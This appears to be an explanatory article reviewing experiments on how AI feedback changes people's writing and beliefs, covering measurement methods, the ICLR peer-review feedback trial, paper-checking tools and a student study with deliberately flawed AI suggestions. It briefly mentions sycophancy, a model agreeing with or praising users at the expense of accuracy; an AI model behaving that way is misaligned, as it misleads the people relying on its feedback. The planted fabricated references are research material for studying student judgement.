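# How AI feedback changes what people write and believe

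## Kinds of AI feedback and how their effects are measured

AI feedback on writing is a large language model's reply to something a person has written. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs that have learned from a vast body of text how to produce more. People ask for feedback on essays, reviews, social media posts and statements of opinion. Most of what researchers know about its effects comes from experiments in which participants write something, read a model's reply, and then revise the text or report their opinion again. The experiments differ in the purpose of the reply and in what researchers count as an effect.

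Suppose a resident writes to the local council: "The council should close Mill Street to cars on Saturdays, because the shops there would get more customers." A model could give feedback on this argument in at least four ways.

| Kind of feedback | Reply to the Mill Street claim |
|---|---|
| Argumentative | Many Saturday customers drive in from the villages. If the street closes they will go to the retail park, where parking is free. |
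| Supportive | People on foot stop at more shop windows than people driving past. The street would also be safer for small children. |
| Restating | Shops on Mill Street would attract more customers if the council kept cars out on Saturdays. |
| Suggested edits | Change "would" to "could". Give the hours. Name a town that has tried this and say how its shops did. |

The first three kinds follow the instructions that Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, gave to OpenAI's GPT-4 for replying to short fact-checking notes. One told the model to argue against the note and keep to the opposing side, another to justify the note and add arguments where possible, and the third to rephrase it without adding evidence or contradicting it. Argumentative feedback is narrower than criticism because the model objects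 to sound notes as readily as to poor ones. A critic who agreed about Mill Street but found the letter thin would ask for evidence, as the suggested edits do. Models can also give supportive feedback without being told to, through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy.

### Four outcomes

Suppose the resident reads the objection about the villagers and adds the sentence "Drivers could still park behind the church." The resident has changed the text and used the feedback, since the new sentence answers the objection, though the two share hardly a word. The letter's readers would have to judge whether it is better. The resident's belief may be unchanged, or a little firmer now that they have an answer. Another resident might leave the letter alone but privately begin to have doubts.

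A study can ask whether the text changed, whether it took in the feedback (uptake), whether it improved, and whether the writer's belief changed. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others, and whether people liked the feedback is a separate question too. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants chatted with an adviser before deciding on a donation to charity. They preferred the language model, which offered more facts and gave reasons more often than the human advisers did. Yet donations did not differ between people who had advice from a model, advice from a human, or none. One likely reason is that both kinds of adviser suggested nearly the same sum, about £36. Participants' own reports of how much the advice had changed their mind did differ between the two kinds of adviser, so such reports may not be a reliable measure of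 its effect.

### Measuring a text

The edit rate is the share of writers who change anything after reading feedback. If 30 of 100 residents alter their letters, the rate is 30%, whether they move a comma or start again. The rate can be high even when writers adopt only part of the advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, 81% of participants revised their portfolio after an AI recommendation, but they still gave considerable weight to their first choice and often made changes that the AI had not recommended.

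Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Changing "shops would get more customers" to "shops could get more customers" takes one word substitution, so the distance is 1, or 0.2 when divided by the original's five words. Inserting "not" after "would" in the original also gives a distance of 1, but it reverses the claim. The restating reply in the table is many edits away from the resident's sentence but means the same thing.

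Cosine similarity comes closer to measuring content. A program turns each text into a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. In the simplest version, the numbers are word counts. With the vocabulary cars, hurt, help, shops, "cars hurt shops" becomes (1, 1, 0, 1) and "cars help shops" becomes (1, 0, 1, 1). The products add up to 2 and each vector has length √3, so the similarity is 2/3, or about 0.67, even though the claims are opposed. "Traffic harms retailers" is similar in meaning to "cars hurt shops" but shares no words with it, so their similarity is 0. Vectors from a language model handle synonyms far better because sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors, but two texts on the same subject can still score high when they disagree.

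The meaning of a similarity score depends on which two texts are compared. Mohammadi and Yasseri calculate two scores. The similarity between the first draft and the revision shows how much the writer changed, with a lower score meaning more change. The similarity between the feedback and the revision, which they call the Feedback Acceptance rate (FA), is meant to show how much of the feedback the writer took up. But a writer who changes nothing can still have a high FA if the feedback resembled the first draft, as it does when the feedback restates the draft.

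Suggested edits require less inference because the software can log whether a writer accepts each one. The acceptance rate, which is the share of suggestions accepted, is probably the cleanest measure of uptake. However, it counts a comma change the same as a new argument, and it misses cases where a writer rejects a suggestion but fixes the problem another way.

Researchers use judges to assess whether a text got better, because none of these numbers measures that. The judges should be blind, meaning they don't know which version came first or what feedback the writer saw. Mohammadi and Yasseri recruited 1,354 new participants to rate notes for helpfulness from 0 to 10. Because some raters are more generous than others, the researchers converted the scores into z-scores, which give each score's distance from that rater's own average in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). For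 example, a rater who gives three notes 8, 6 and 4 and a rater who gives them 5, 4 and 3 have the same z-scores of +1, 0 and −1. The researchers then classed each revised note as improved, unchanged or declined, based on the change in its average score. Helpfulness is still a matter of opinion, and the researchers acknowledge that professional fact-checkers might have judged the same notes differently.

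### Measuring a belief

Researchers usually measure a change in belief by asking the same question before and after the feedback. For example, they might ask residents how much they agree, from 1 to 7, that the council should close Mill Street. A resident whose answer goes from 6 to 4 has moved two points towards opposing the closure.

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) describes several weaknesses of a single question of this kind. It is unreliable, since the same person may answer 5 one day and 6 the next. Someone who starts at 7, the top of the scale, cannot report a stronger opinion later. Extreme first answers are also partly due to chance, so people who give them tend to answer closer to the middle the second time, whatever they read in between (regression to the mean). Taber and Lodge added up the answers to six questions instead.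 They also criticise a much-cited 1979 study of opinions on the death penalty for asking participants whether their views had become more extreme rather than measuring those views twice. A comparison group that gets no feedback helps researchers separate the effect of feedback from regression to the mean, because extreme answers in that group move towards the middle too.

### Odds ratios and log-odds

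If 60 of 100 texts improve in one group, the odds of improvement are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 50 of 100 improve in another group, the odds are 1. The odds ratio between the two groups is 1.5 divided by 1, or 1.5. Improvement is only 1.2 times as likely in the first group, not 1.5 times, because 60% is 1.2 times 50%. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and the difference in log-odds between two groups is the logarithm of their odds ratio, here about 0.41. If the groups do not differ, the odds ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

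Statistical models often report the change in log-odds per unit of some score, so the size of a coefficient depends on the size of the unit. On a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1, one unit is the entire scale. A coefficient of 3.6 then corresponds to an odds ratio of about 37 between the two ends of the scale, but only about 1.4 between two texts whose scores differ by 0.1.

### Random assignment, and the trouble with comparing users

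Writers who seek objections probably differ from writers who seek praise, so experimenters assign feedback at random. Random assignment spreads skill, diligence and stubbornness evenly across the groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. Researchers can then attribute a difference in average results to the feedback.

That holds for the groups as drawn, but not once researchers leave out some writers because of something that happened after the feedback arrived, such as whether they used it. Here is an invented experiment with 100 writers in each group.

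| | Objections | Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Writers who used the feedback | 40 | 80 |
| Improved, among users | 24 (60%) | 40 (50%) |
| Improved, among the rest | 12 of 60 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Improved, among all 100 | 36 | 44 |

Objections do better than restatement among users (60% to 50%) but worse among everyone (36% to 44%). The odds ratio for objections against restatement is 1.5 among users and 0.72 among everyone.

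The people who use objections differ from the people who use restatements. Suppose that each group contains 40 keen writers who use whatever feedback they get, 40 casual writers who will use a restatement, because it requires no work, but ignore an objection, and 20 who ignore everything. Then only keen writers use objections, while both keen and casual writers use restatements, and the casual writers may lower the share of users who improve. The table shows that 40 users of restatements improved, but not how many of them were keen. If 26 were keen and 14 casual, restatements work better than objections for keen writers, by 65% to 60%, and objections look better among users only because no casual writers used them. If 22 were keen and 18 casual, objections work better for keen writers, by 60% to 55%.

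Comparing all 100 writers assigned objections with all 100 assigned restatement is an intention-to-treat comparison. It estimates how texts would change if everyone on a website got objections, which its operators would want to know before switching the feature on. It doesn't show how an objection affects a writer who takes it seriously, which is often what researchers most want to know and is much harder to establish. With only 100 writers in each group, the estimate would also be imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, would run from about 6 points in favour of objections to about 22 in favour of restatement.

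Experienced researchers make this mistake. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, checked 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals and found that 35 had dropped participants or adjusted the results based on something the treatment could have affected. They show that the resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction. Their example is a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. Suppose researchers look only at students whose interest in politics is low afterwards. The class could then appear to reduce voting, because the students who took it are those it failed to interest, while the students who did not take it include many it would have interested.

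Coppock (2019) discusses a study in which researchers emailed election officials under different names. Officials answered 70.5% of the emails from senders with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from senders with Latino names. That comparison is sound, but the researchers also compared how friendly the replies were, which leaves out every official who did not reply. The officials least friendly to Latino senders may well be among those left out.

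### Expectations from before language models

Psychologists were measuring how far people follow advice long before machines could write it. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people discount advice relative to their own opinion. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves toward the adviser's answer divided by the distance between their first answer and the adviser's. In a sample question from Yaniv (2004), *Receiving Other People's Advice*, a participant guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and the adviser says 1830. A final answer of 1885 would cover 20 of the 75 years, a weight of 0.27. Yaniv found the same average weight among 30 students, whose advisers were about as accurate as they were, so equal weighting (0.5) would have been reasonable. Even this small movement cut the average error from 56 years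 to 45. In a further experiment, the better-informed students gave the least weight to the advice furthest from their own answer. Yaniv's explanation for the discounting is that people can see their own reasons but not the adviser's. A language model usually supplies reasons, which might shrink the discount, but *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) still reports weights below 0.5 in a forecasting task, with 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert.

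People resist arguments that contradict their views. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had students rate short arguments on seven disputed issues, including the death penalty and hitting children. On five of the seven, students judged arguments against their own view to be about half as strong as arguments for it. They also spent longer reading the opposing arguments and, in a follow-up task, produced more rebuttals to conclusions they opposed. Taber and Lodge found the same pattern with material from real campaign groups on gun control and affirmative action, and reported that politically knowledgeable participants ended with more extreme views than they started with. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested the conclusion many scholars had drawn, that contrary evidence tends to backfire.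 In three large experiments, including one on gun control run days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, people moved, if at all, in the direction of the evidence. A few individuals could still have hardened their views without this showing in the averages. Taken together, this older research suggests that writers will use objections reluctantly and that their beliefs, if they shift, will shift slightly towards the objection.

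## AI comments on peer reviews at a machine-learning conference

Before a scientific conference accepts a paper, several researchers in the field review it, listing its strengths and weaknesses, asking the authors questions and scoring it. In autumn 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tried out AI feedback on the reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports on the trial, in which a language model commented on nearly 19,000 reviews. The reviewers were experts who had already submitted their judgements and had not asked for comments. They knew that a model had written the comments, and they could ignore them. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see the comments.

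### What the model commented on

The system checked reviews for vague comments, misreadings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. The researchers' instructions to the model give examples of each. A reviewer who calls a paper's novelty limited without saying why is asked to name the closest earlier papers and explain how they differ. A reviewer who complains that results are missing when the paper contains them is shown the passage and asked whether it answers the concern. A reviewer who calls a paper embarrassing and its authors unfit for research is politely asked to comment only on the work.

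The model did not see the scores and was told to skip any comment that mentioned a score or discussed the paper's strengths. Reviewers could therefore expect it to ask for reasons behind vague criticism but not vague praise.

Each set of comments took five calls to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.5. The first two calls independently drafted lists of comments from the same paper and review. The third merged the lists and removed duplicates. The fourth checked quotations and factual claims against the paper, and deleted nitpicking and empty praise. The fifth put the result into a standard format. Four automated tests, which also used language models, then rejected feedback that only praised the reviewer, addressed the paper's authors instead of the reviewer, repeated the review or had the wrong format. If the feedback failed, all five calls ran again, and if it failed a second time, the reviewer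 received no feedback. None of the tests checked whether the feedback was true, so accuracy depended on the fourth call.

### How many reviewers revised

Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. They selected no reviews for feedback in the first group, a random half of each paper's reviews in the second, and every review in the third. In total, they selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as controls. Comments appeared about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, and reviewers could edit their reviews until the review period ended.

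In the feedback group, 18,946 reviews received comments. The model found nothing to improve in another 2,692, and its feedback on a further 829 failed the tests. The reviews without comments made up 15.7% of the group. Thakkar and colleagues report 7.9%, which is the share of all reviews at the conference.

Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, against 9.4% of those in the control group. The researchers counted only updates with an edit distance above 5, to exclude corrected typos and changed scores. The gap of 17 percentage points slightly overstates the effect, because the 26.6% figure leaves out reviews in the feedback group that the model judged good enough to need no comments, while the control group still includes similar reviews. Among all 22,467 reviews in the feedback group, reviewers updated at least 22.4%, or about 23.9% if the reviews without comments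 were revised as often as those in the control group. The gap is then about 13 to 14.5 points, so the feedback still more than doubled the update rate.

The difference in length depends heavily on which groups are compared. The first two columns below compare the groups as assigned, and the last two compare reviewers who chose to revise with those who did not.

| Average number of words | Control group | Feedback group | Got comments, did not update | Got comments, updated |
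|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the review | 7.0 | 21.0 | 2.1 | 80.3 |
| In authors' rebuttals | 807 | 855 | 840 | 896 |
| In reviewers' replies to rebuttals | 110 | 116 | 115 | 129 |

Being selected for feedback added 14 words to the average review. The average increase of 80 words that Thakkar and colleagues highlight covers only the reviews that reviewers updated after feedback, and reviewers who revised without feedback also added many words. Control reviews grew by 7 words on average, although reviewers updated fewer than one in ten of them. If the control reviews that weren't updated grew by 2 words, like the reviews that weren't updated after feedback, then the updated control reviews grew by about 54 words on average. The feedback seems to have lengthened reviews mainly by getting more reviewers to revise, and only partly by making each revision longer.

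### How many suggestions they adopted

Reviewers received 69,836 AI comments on 18,946 reviews and adopted 12,222 of them, or 17.5% (the paper reports 17.7%). Those who updated their reviews adopted two thirds of the comments they received. Most of the unused comments went unused because the reviewer didn't change the review.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 3.5 both to write the comments and to judge, by comparing each review before and after, whether the reviewer had clearly used each suggestion. On 222 comments that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model's labels matched theirs 92% of the time, and when they rechecked the disagreements, they mostly found the model's label correct. A bigger weakness is the lack of a baseline, since some reviewers would have made the same changes unprompted. The researchers could have generated comments on control reviews without showing them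 to the reviewers, then counted how many of the suggested changes the reviewers made anyway.

Adopted suggestions all count equally, but some took reviewers much more work than others. One reviewer had objected that a paper tested its method on only one kind of visual task. The model offered two sample questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. Another reviewer, asked why a mathematical assumption was a problem, wrote a long new paragraph with references to earlier research. In the first case, the model supplied content, although Thakkar and colleagues designed it to improve reviewers' existing points without adding new ones.

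### Quality, scores and discussion

To test whether the revised reviews were better, Thakkar and colleagues showed two AI researchers the earlier and later versions of 100 reviews without saying which was which. The raters preferred the later version 89% of the time. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the conference's own summary by Zou and Thakkar, describes this as feedback improving quality in 89% of cases. But all 100 were updated reviews whose reviewers had received three or four comments and adopted more than 60% of them. Reviewers adopted even one comment in fewer than a quarter of the reviews that received any. The raters also saw no updated reviews from the control group, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement came from the AI's comments or from reviewers taking a second look at their own work. Length may also have swayed the raters. Thakkar and colleagues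 cite research in which people judging reviews were highly susceptible to it.

Average score changes did not differ significantly between the groups as assigned, either before or after the authors' rebuttals. Reviewers who received feedback were slightly more likely to change at least one score (8.1% against 7.5% before the rebuttals, and 31.7% against 30.6% during them). The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers with none. This difference is not statistically significant, but with about 11,500 papers, the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a rise of about three percentage points.

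Reviewers who updated their reviews after feedback were more likely than those who did not to lower their score for the paper's soundness and to raise their stated confidence. During the rebuttals, they also raised most scores by more than the others did. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as a sign of growing confidence and engagement. However, reviewers who submitted well before the deadline were also more likely to update, so the two groups probably differed in diligence from the start.

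The longer rebuttals are harder to explain. Authors wrote an average of 48 more words in reply to reviews in the feedback group, which is good evidence of an effect because it compares the groups as assigned. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that clearer reviews gave authors more to respond to, but reviewers had updated fewer than a quarter of the reviews in this group. For the updates alone to account for the difference, authors would have had to write about 200 extra words in reply to each updated review, when the reviews themselves had grown by 80 words. Perhaps a better review from one reviewer led authors to answer the others more fully, or reviewers who didn't change their reviews still used the comments in the discussion.

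### Why some reviewers left their reviews alone

In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the comments and interviewed nine of them. The sample is small, 88% male and mostly early in their careers, and people interested in the tool were probably more likely to answer. Forty of the 51 said they had considered revising, and 29 (57%) said they had done so. That is about twice the rate in the trial, but the survey counts reviewers while the trial counts reviews. A reviewer who edited one of four reviews would count as having revised in the survey, but as one update out of four in the trial.

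Nineteen reviewers described their changes. Nine added explanations or examples, six made their wording clearer and five gave authors more concrete guidance. One reported changing some language "but not my decisions". Reviewers also rated the comments on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings were slightly above the midpoint for relevance (4.5), but did not differ reliably from it for usefulness (4.2) or constructiveness (3.9).

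Eleven reviewers explained why they had changed nothing. Some thought their reviews were already clear, and others objected that the comments were about wording and ignored substance. One blamed laziness. In an interview, a reviewer who had asked for an extra experiment said the AI had suggested he also ask why the authors had not run it, which he found strange. He disliked being criticised by an AI after he had finished, and said he did not go back to a review once it was written. Chen and colleagues conclude that reviewers can accept that a tool improved their text and still not find it helpful, because they see their job as judging research and wording as a minor part of it.

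More experienced reviewers were less likely to edit, with a rank correlation of −0.30 between experience and editing (0 means no relationship, and −1 means that editing always falls as experience rises). This fits Yaniv's finding that better-informed people give less weight to advice far from their own opinion, but the evidence is weak. With 51 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to almost 0. Chen and colleagues also tested six background factors against both the intention to revise and actual revision. If those twelve tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong more than a third of the time. If the correlation is real, it may be because experienced reviewers write reviews that need less editing, rather than because they are stubborn. The survey could not check this because the researchers did not have access to the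 reviews.

### Clearer criticism and changed minds

The ICLR trial provides little evidence about whether AI can persuade experts, because few of the AI's comments corrected reviewers. Most resembled suggested edits far more than argumentative feedback, and nearly half were requests to make a concern about methods more specific. The system seldom pointed out misreadings because its instructions required certainty and an exact quote from the paper. A reviewer could adopt every suggestion and end up with a more convincing case for rejecting the paper, so average scores might have stayed the same even if reviewers had trusted the model completely.

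The AI comes closest to arguing with reviewers when it comments on their misreadings of a paper. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models, and the AI pointed to a table with results for Llama 2. The reviewer took the correction into account, but instead of withdrawing the question, changed it to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

Asking reviewers for reasons may also change their judgement. The reviewer who wrote the long paragraph about a mathematical assumption had at first called the assumption strong. The new version acknowledged that the paper explains when the assumption holds, and presented the issue as future work. That is a milder criticism, but one example chosen by the researchers cannot show how often this happens. A proper test of persuasion would have a model dispute randomly chosen verdicts and then compare the scores.

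### Later trials with reviewers

ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for computational linguistics conferences, has since tried a voluntary tool called REVAS. According to its report *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026), reviewers paste in the weaknesses section of a draft and get comments on qualities such as specificity. The tool is given only the review, so it cannot catch misreadings of the paper. In March 2026 it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and by its own measurements the reviews improved after reviewers edited them. This is much weaker evidence than the ICLR trial, because there was no control group and the tool was grading revisions made in response to its own advice. A version for the following May also flags some poor reasons for rejecting a paper, such as that its method is too simple or its topic too niche, which comes closer to challenging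 a reviewer's verdict.

Reviewers' own use of AI makes new trials harder to interpret. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted in a later survey that they had used one anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one use that the rules did not allow. When people in both groups use AI, comparing the groups as assigned tends to understate its effect.

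NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, designed an experiment for its 2026 reviewers that avoids the main weakness in ICLR's quality ratings. Reviewers work without help, with open-ended help from a model, or with more structured help. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of papers, then assess the reviews without knowing what help, if any, each reviewer had. These ratings can cover reviews from every condition, including those by reviewers who made little use of the model.

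### AI comments on authors' own work

Conferences have also begun to offer authors AI comments on their papers. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence added an AI review, labelled as such, to every main-track submission for 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants valued the thoroughness of these reviews but complained that they were too long, nitpicked, contained factual errors and showed a shallow grasp of research fields.

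The largest randomised trial with authors took place outside any conference. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran in 2024. The researchers chose papers at random from arXiv, where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication, and emailed their authors a link to AI feedback. The analysis covers 31,020 papers. Over the next month, authors posted an average of 0.044 revised versions per paper in the feedback group and 0.039 in the control group. The relative increase is 12.55%, but it amounts to about five extra revisions per thousand papers. The researchers left out papers that had been revised before the emails went out. Unlike dropping people who ignore feedback, this does not bias the comparison, because the feedback could not have influenced those revisions.

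The effect was far smaller than at ICLR, where people were in the middle of reviewing and could read the comments beside their own text. Here, authors had posted their papers one to five months earlier and had to open an unexpected email and follow a link. The control group received no email, so a reminder about the paper may explain part of the increase in revisions. Wang and colleagues think it probably doesn't explain all of it, partly because authors who received feedback also used language models slightly more in later papers. The increase was statistically significant among less established authors and those outside English-speaking countries, and close to zero or uncertain among the rest.

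Google's Paper Assistant Tool looks for mistakes in proofs and experiments, not just problems with presentation. It divides a paper into parts, spends more computing time on the harder ones and combines the results into a report. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested it on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 known errors in equations or proofs. It found 89.7% of the errors, compared with 55.2% for a single request to the same Gemini model. The test didn't measure how often the tool reports errors that don't exist.

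Authors first used the tool at scale in November 2025, before submitting to the 2026 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that authors had opted in for over 80% of submitted papers by the end. One author learned that a simple bug, overlooked for months, had made a proof entirely incorrect. In a survey of 124 authors, 11.6% reported significant errors in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix. Only 55.8% thought the comments were mostly or entirely factual, but 92.7% found them very or mostly helpful, so many authors evidently tolerated false alarms in order to find real errors.

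At ICML 2026, the tool commented on about 4,500 papers. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results found such gaps, and that 31% of respondents with experiments ran new ones because of the feedback. The published satisfaction figures conflict. In the retrospective, which had 869 responses, 73.3% of authors found the feedback very or mostly helpful, compared with 90.7% in the later paper, which had 733. Both surveys also depend on who chose to reply, and neither conference had a control group to show how many errors authors would have caught by themselves.

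Even so, these reports contain clearer cases of people changing their minds than the ICLR trial does. An author who confirms a gap in a proof stops believing that the proof works. The author also doesn't have to trust the model, because anyone with the right training can check a step in a proof, unlike a reviewer's verdict that a paper lacks novelty.

Authors can also respond to an objection without changing their minds. *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, by Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, advises authors who disagree with a suggestion to work out why and add a justification that answers reviewers in advance. ICLR, which had first tried giving AI comments to its reviewers, gave its authors the same tool and similar advice in September 2026 (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*).

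## Students choosing between sound and flawed AI suggestions

The authors who tried Google's tool could tolerate false alarms because they could check each reported error themselves. Students often lack the knowledge to do that. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) measured how well students cope by giving them AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong half the time. It also tested a simple remedy, making students write down a reason for each decision.

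If students accept 90% of an AI's suggestions, the suggestions may have been good, or the students may not have read them. Tao and colleagues planted the errors, so they knew which suggestions students should reject and could measure students' judgement separately from their willingness to accept suggestions.

### Four sound suggestions and four flawed ones

The experiment took place during class in a data science course at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal that took a side in a debate about teaching methods and explained how data could test their position. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then gave eight suggestions for each draft. Four were sound, and the other four each had a different flaw that the researchers had specified.

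Suppose a student argues that pupils learn more if they attempt a problem before the teacher explains the method, and proposes comparing test scores from classes taught in each order. The invented examples below show how the four flaws could appear in AI suggestions for this proposal.

| Flaw | What is wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The theory is made up or misapplied, and the references are fictitious | Support your hypothesis with echo learning theory and its founding paper of 2014. (Neither exists.) |
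| Decontextualisation | The data have nothing to do with the question | Add a national survey of school buildings to strengthen the analysis. |
| Invalid inference | The conclusion does not follow from the result | If both groups score the same, conclude that attempting the problem first works better. |
| Genre mismatch | The structure does not suit a proposal | Open with a long history of teaching methods and put your hypothesis after it. |

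The first author read 152 of the real suggestions and found the intended flaw in every flawed one. Five of the 76 that were meant to be sound also had problems, such as a complaint about a writing fault the draft did not have. Students who rejected those five were right, but the analysis counts them as turning down good advice.

Students saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI content can include mistakes. One group only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while a second group also had to give a brief written reason for each decision. The model then rewrote each draft to include whatever the student had accepted.

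A third group could accept all, some or none of the suggestions, as commercial chatbots usually allow. Because of a configuration error, students who chose "some" could not select more than one suggestion. The initial choice between all, some and none is still usable, but the researchers could not analyse which suggestions this group accepted. The main comparison is therefore between the other two groups, which had 129 students in total.

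### What students accepted

| | Choice only (65 students) | Choice with a reason (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Overall acceptance rate | 73% | 63.5% |
| Correct decisions | 58% | 72.5% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |

The third and fourth rows follow from the first two, because half the suggestions were flawed. A decision is correct if the student accepted a sound suggestion or rejected a flawed one. A student who accepted every suggestion without reading it would be right half the time, so 58% is a poor result. Having to give reasons lowered the acceptance rate by about 10 points and raised the share of correct decisions by about 15.

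Acceptance fell for each of the four flawed suggestions. Giving reasons cut the odds of accepting a flawed suggestion by about 73% in a statistical model that accounts for some students accepting suggestions more readily than others. Acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, but this could easily be due to chance, and the data don't rule out a small fall.

The evidence is weaker on whether having to give reasons made students less likely to accept every suggestion. Twenty students accepted all eight when they only had to choose, and ten did when they also had to give reasons. Tao and colleagues report a p-value of .068, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if giving reasons made no difference. Their figure matches a test with a correction for small samples. Without the correction it would be about .04, so the result is close to the usual .05 threshold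 for statistical significance either way.

Students who accepted every suggestion decided faster than more selective students. In the choice-only group, they took a median of 53 seconds, less than seven seconds per suggestion, while the others took 121 seconds. Among students who had to give reasons, the medians were 123 and 297 seconds. Those who accepted everything while giving reasons took about as long as the selective students in the choice-only group, though they must have spent much of that time typing.

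In the third group, 20 of 62 students (32.3%) accepted everything with a single choice, compared with 30.8% in the choice-only group. Tao and colleagues conclude that making students decide on each suggestion separately does not make them less likely to accept everything at once. But with groups this small, the true difference could be 15 percentage points in either direction. Because of the configuration error, the study also could not test whether separate decisions lead students to accept fewer flawed suggestions, which would have been a more useful comparison.

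It isn't clear why giving reasons helped. The extra time spent writing may have helped, or the request for reasons may have hinted that some of the suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues doubt that suspicion alone explains the result, because suspicious students would also have rejected more of the sound suggestions. But suspicion could also make students read more closely, which would help them tell good suggestions from bad ones. The researchers propose adding a group that writes something equally long but unrelated to the decision, which would at least show how much of the effect comes from time and effort.

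The acceptance rates don't estimate everyday behaviour, because current models get far fewer than half their suggestions wrong. The exercise was also ungraded, so students had little to lose by accepting bad advice.

### The reasons students gave

For every type of flaw, students' most common reason for accepting the suggestion was vague approval, such as "worth adding". Other students relied on a rule of thumb. One accepted the invented theory and gave the reason "extra evidence always nice". Many who accepted the unsuitable structure repeated the AI-generated claim that it would improve the flow.

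Students who rejected a flawed suggestion had not always noticed the flaw. Twenty-four students objected that the invented theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 of the 64 students questioned whether the theory or its references were accurate. One of them could not verify the theory and thought the journal's name sounded made up. Another student asked why they would present evidence against their own side. That student would presumably reject a genuine counterargument too, even though a good proposal should address one. Edwards and Smith's participants similarly judged arguments against their own views to be weaker. The 72.5% of correct decisions therefore overstates how well students understood what was wrong.

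They did better with the invalid inference, and 22 students spotted the faulty logic. A student can find such an error by thinking about the proposal, whereas recognising a made-up theory takes knowledge of the field or a search. Tao and colleagues worry that asking for reasons will mostly help students who already know the subject, widening the gap between them and other students. They could not test this because the activity was anonymous.

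Some instructors in Australia already have students log a 50-to-75-word justification for each decision about AI output, according to a press report that Tao and colleagues cite. Students may fill such logs with stock phrases. In the experiment, some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion.

### Whether the revisions get better

Tao and colleagues did not assess the revised proposals. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) measured revisions in a trial with 354 students on an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. The AI gave suggestions to the 11 teaching assistants who commented on students' essays, and students saw only what these assistants chose to send.

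For each item in the marking guide, the system, FeedbackWriter, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to highlight the relevant sentences, judge whether the essay met the requirement and draft a comment. Comments on unmet requirements were supposed to hint at the answer without giving it away. For example, if a student had considered only how a tax on water would affect consumers, the draft comment was a question about who bears the burden of the tax. The assistant could use the comment, edit it, replace it with a stock comment from earlier years or write a new one.

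The researchers randomly chose which assistants had AI suggestions for the first of two assignments, then swapped the groups for the second. Between drafts, average scores rose from 47% to 69% when assistants had AI suggestions and from 50% to 67% when they did not. After adjustment for the first draft and other differences, the AI suggestions raised scores by about 5 percentage points. Final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so this gain is about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The paper reports an effect of 0.50 standard deviations and a move to the 70th percentile, presumably because it compares the gain with the smaller variation that remains after the adjustments.

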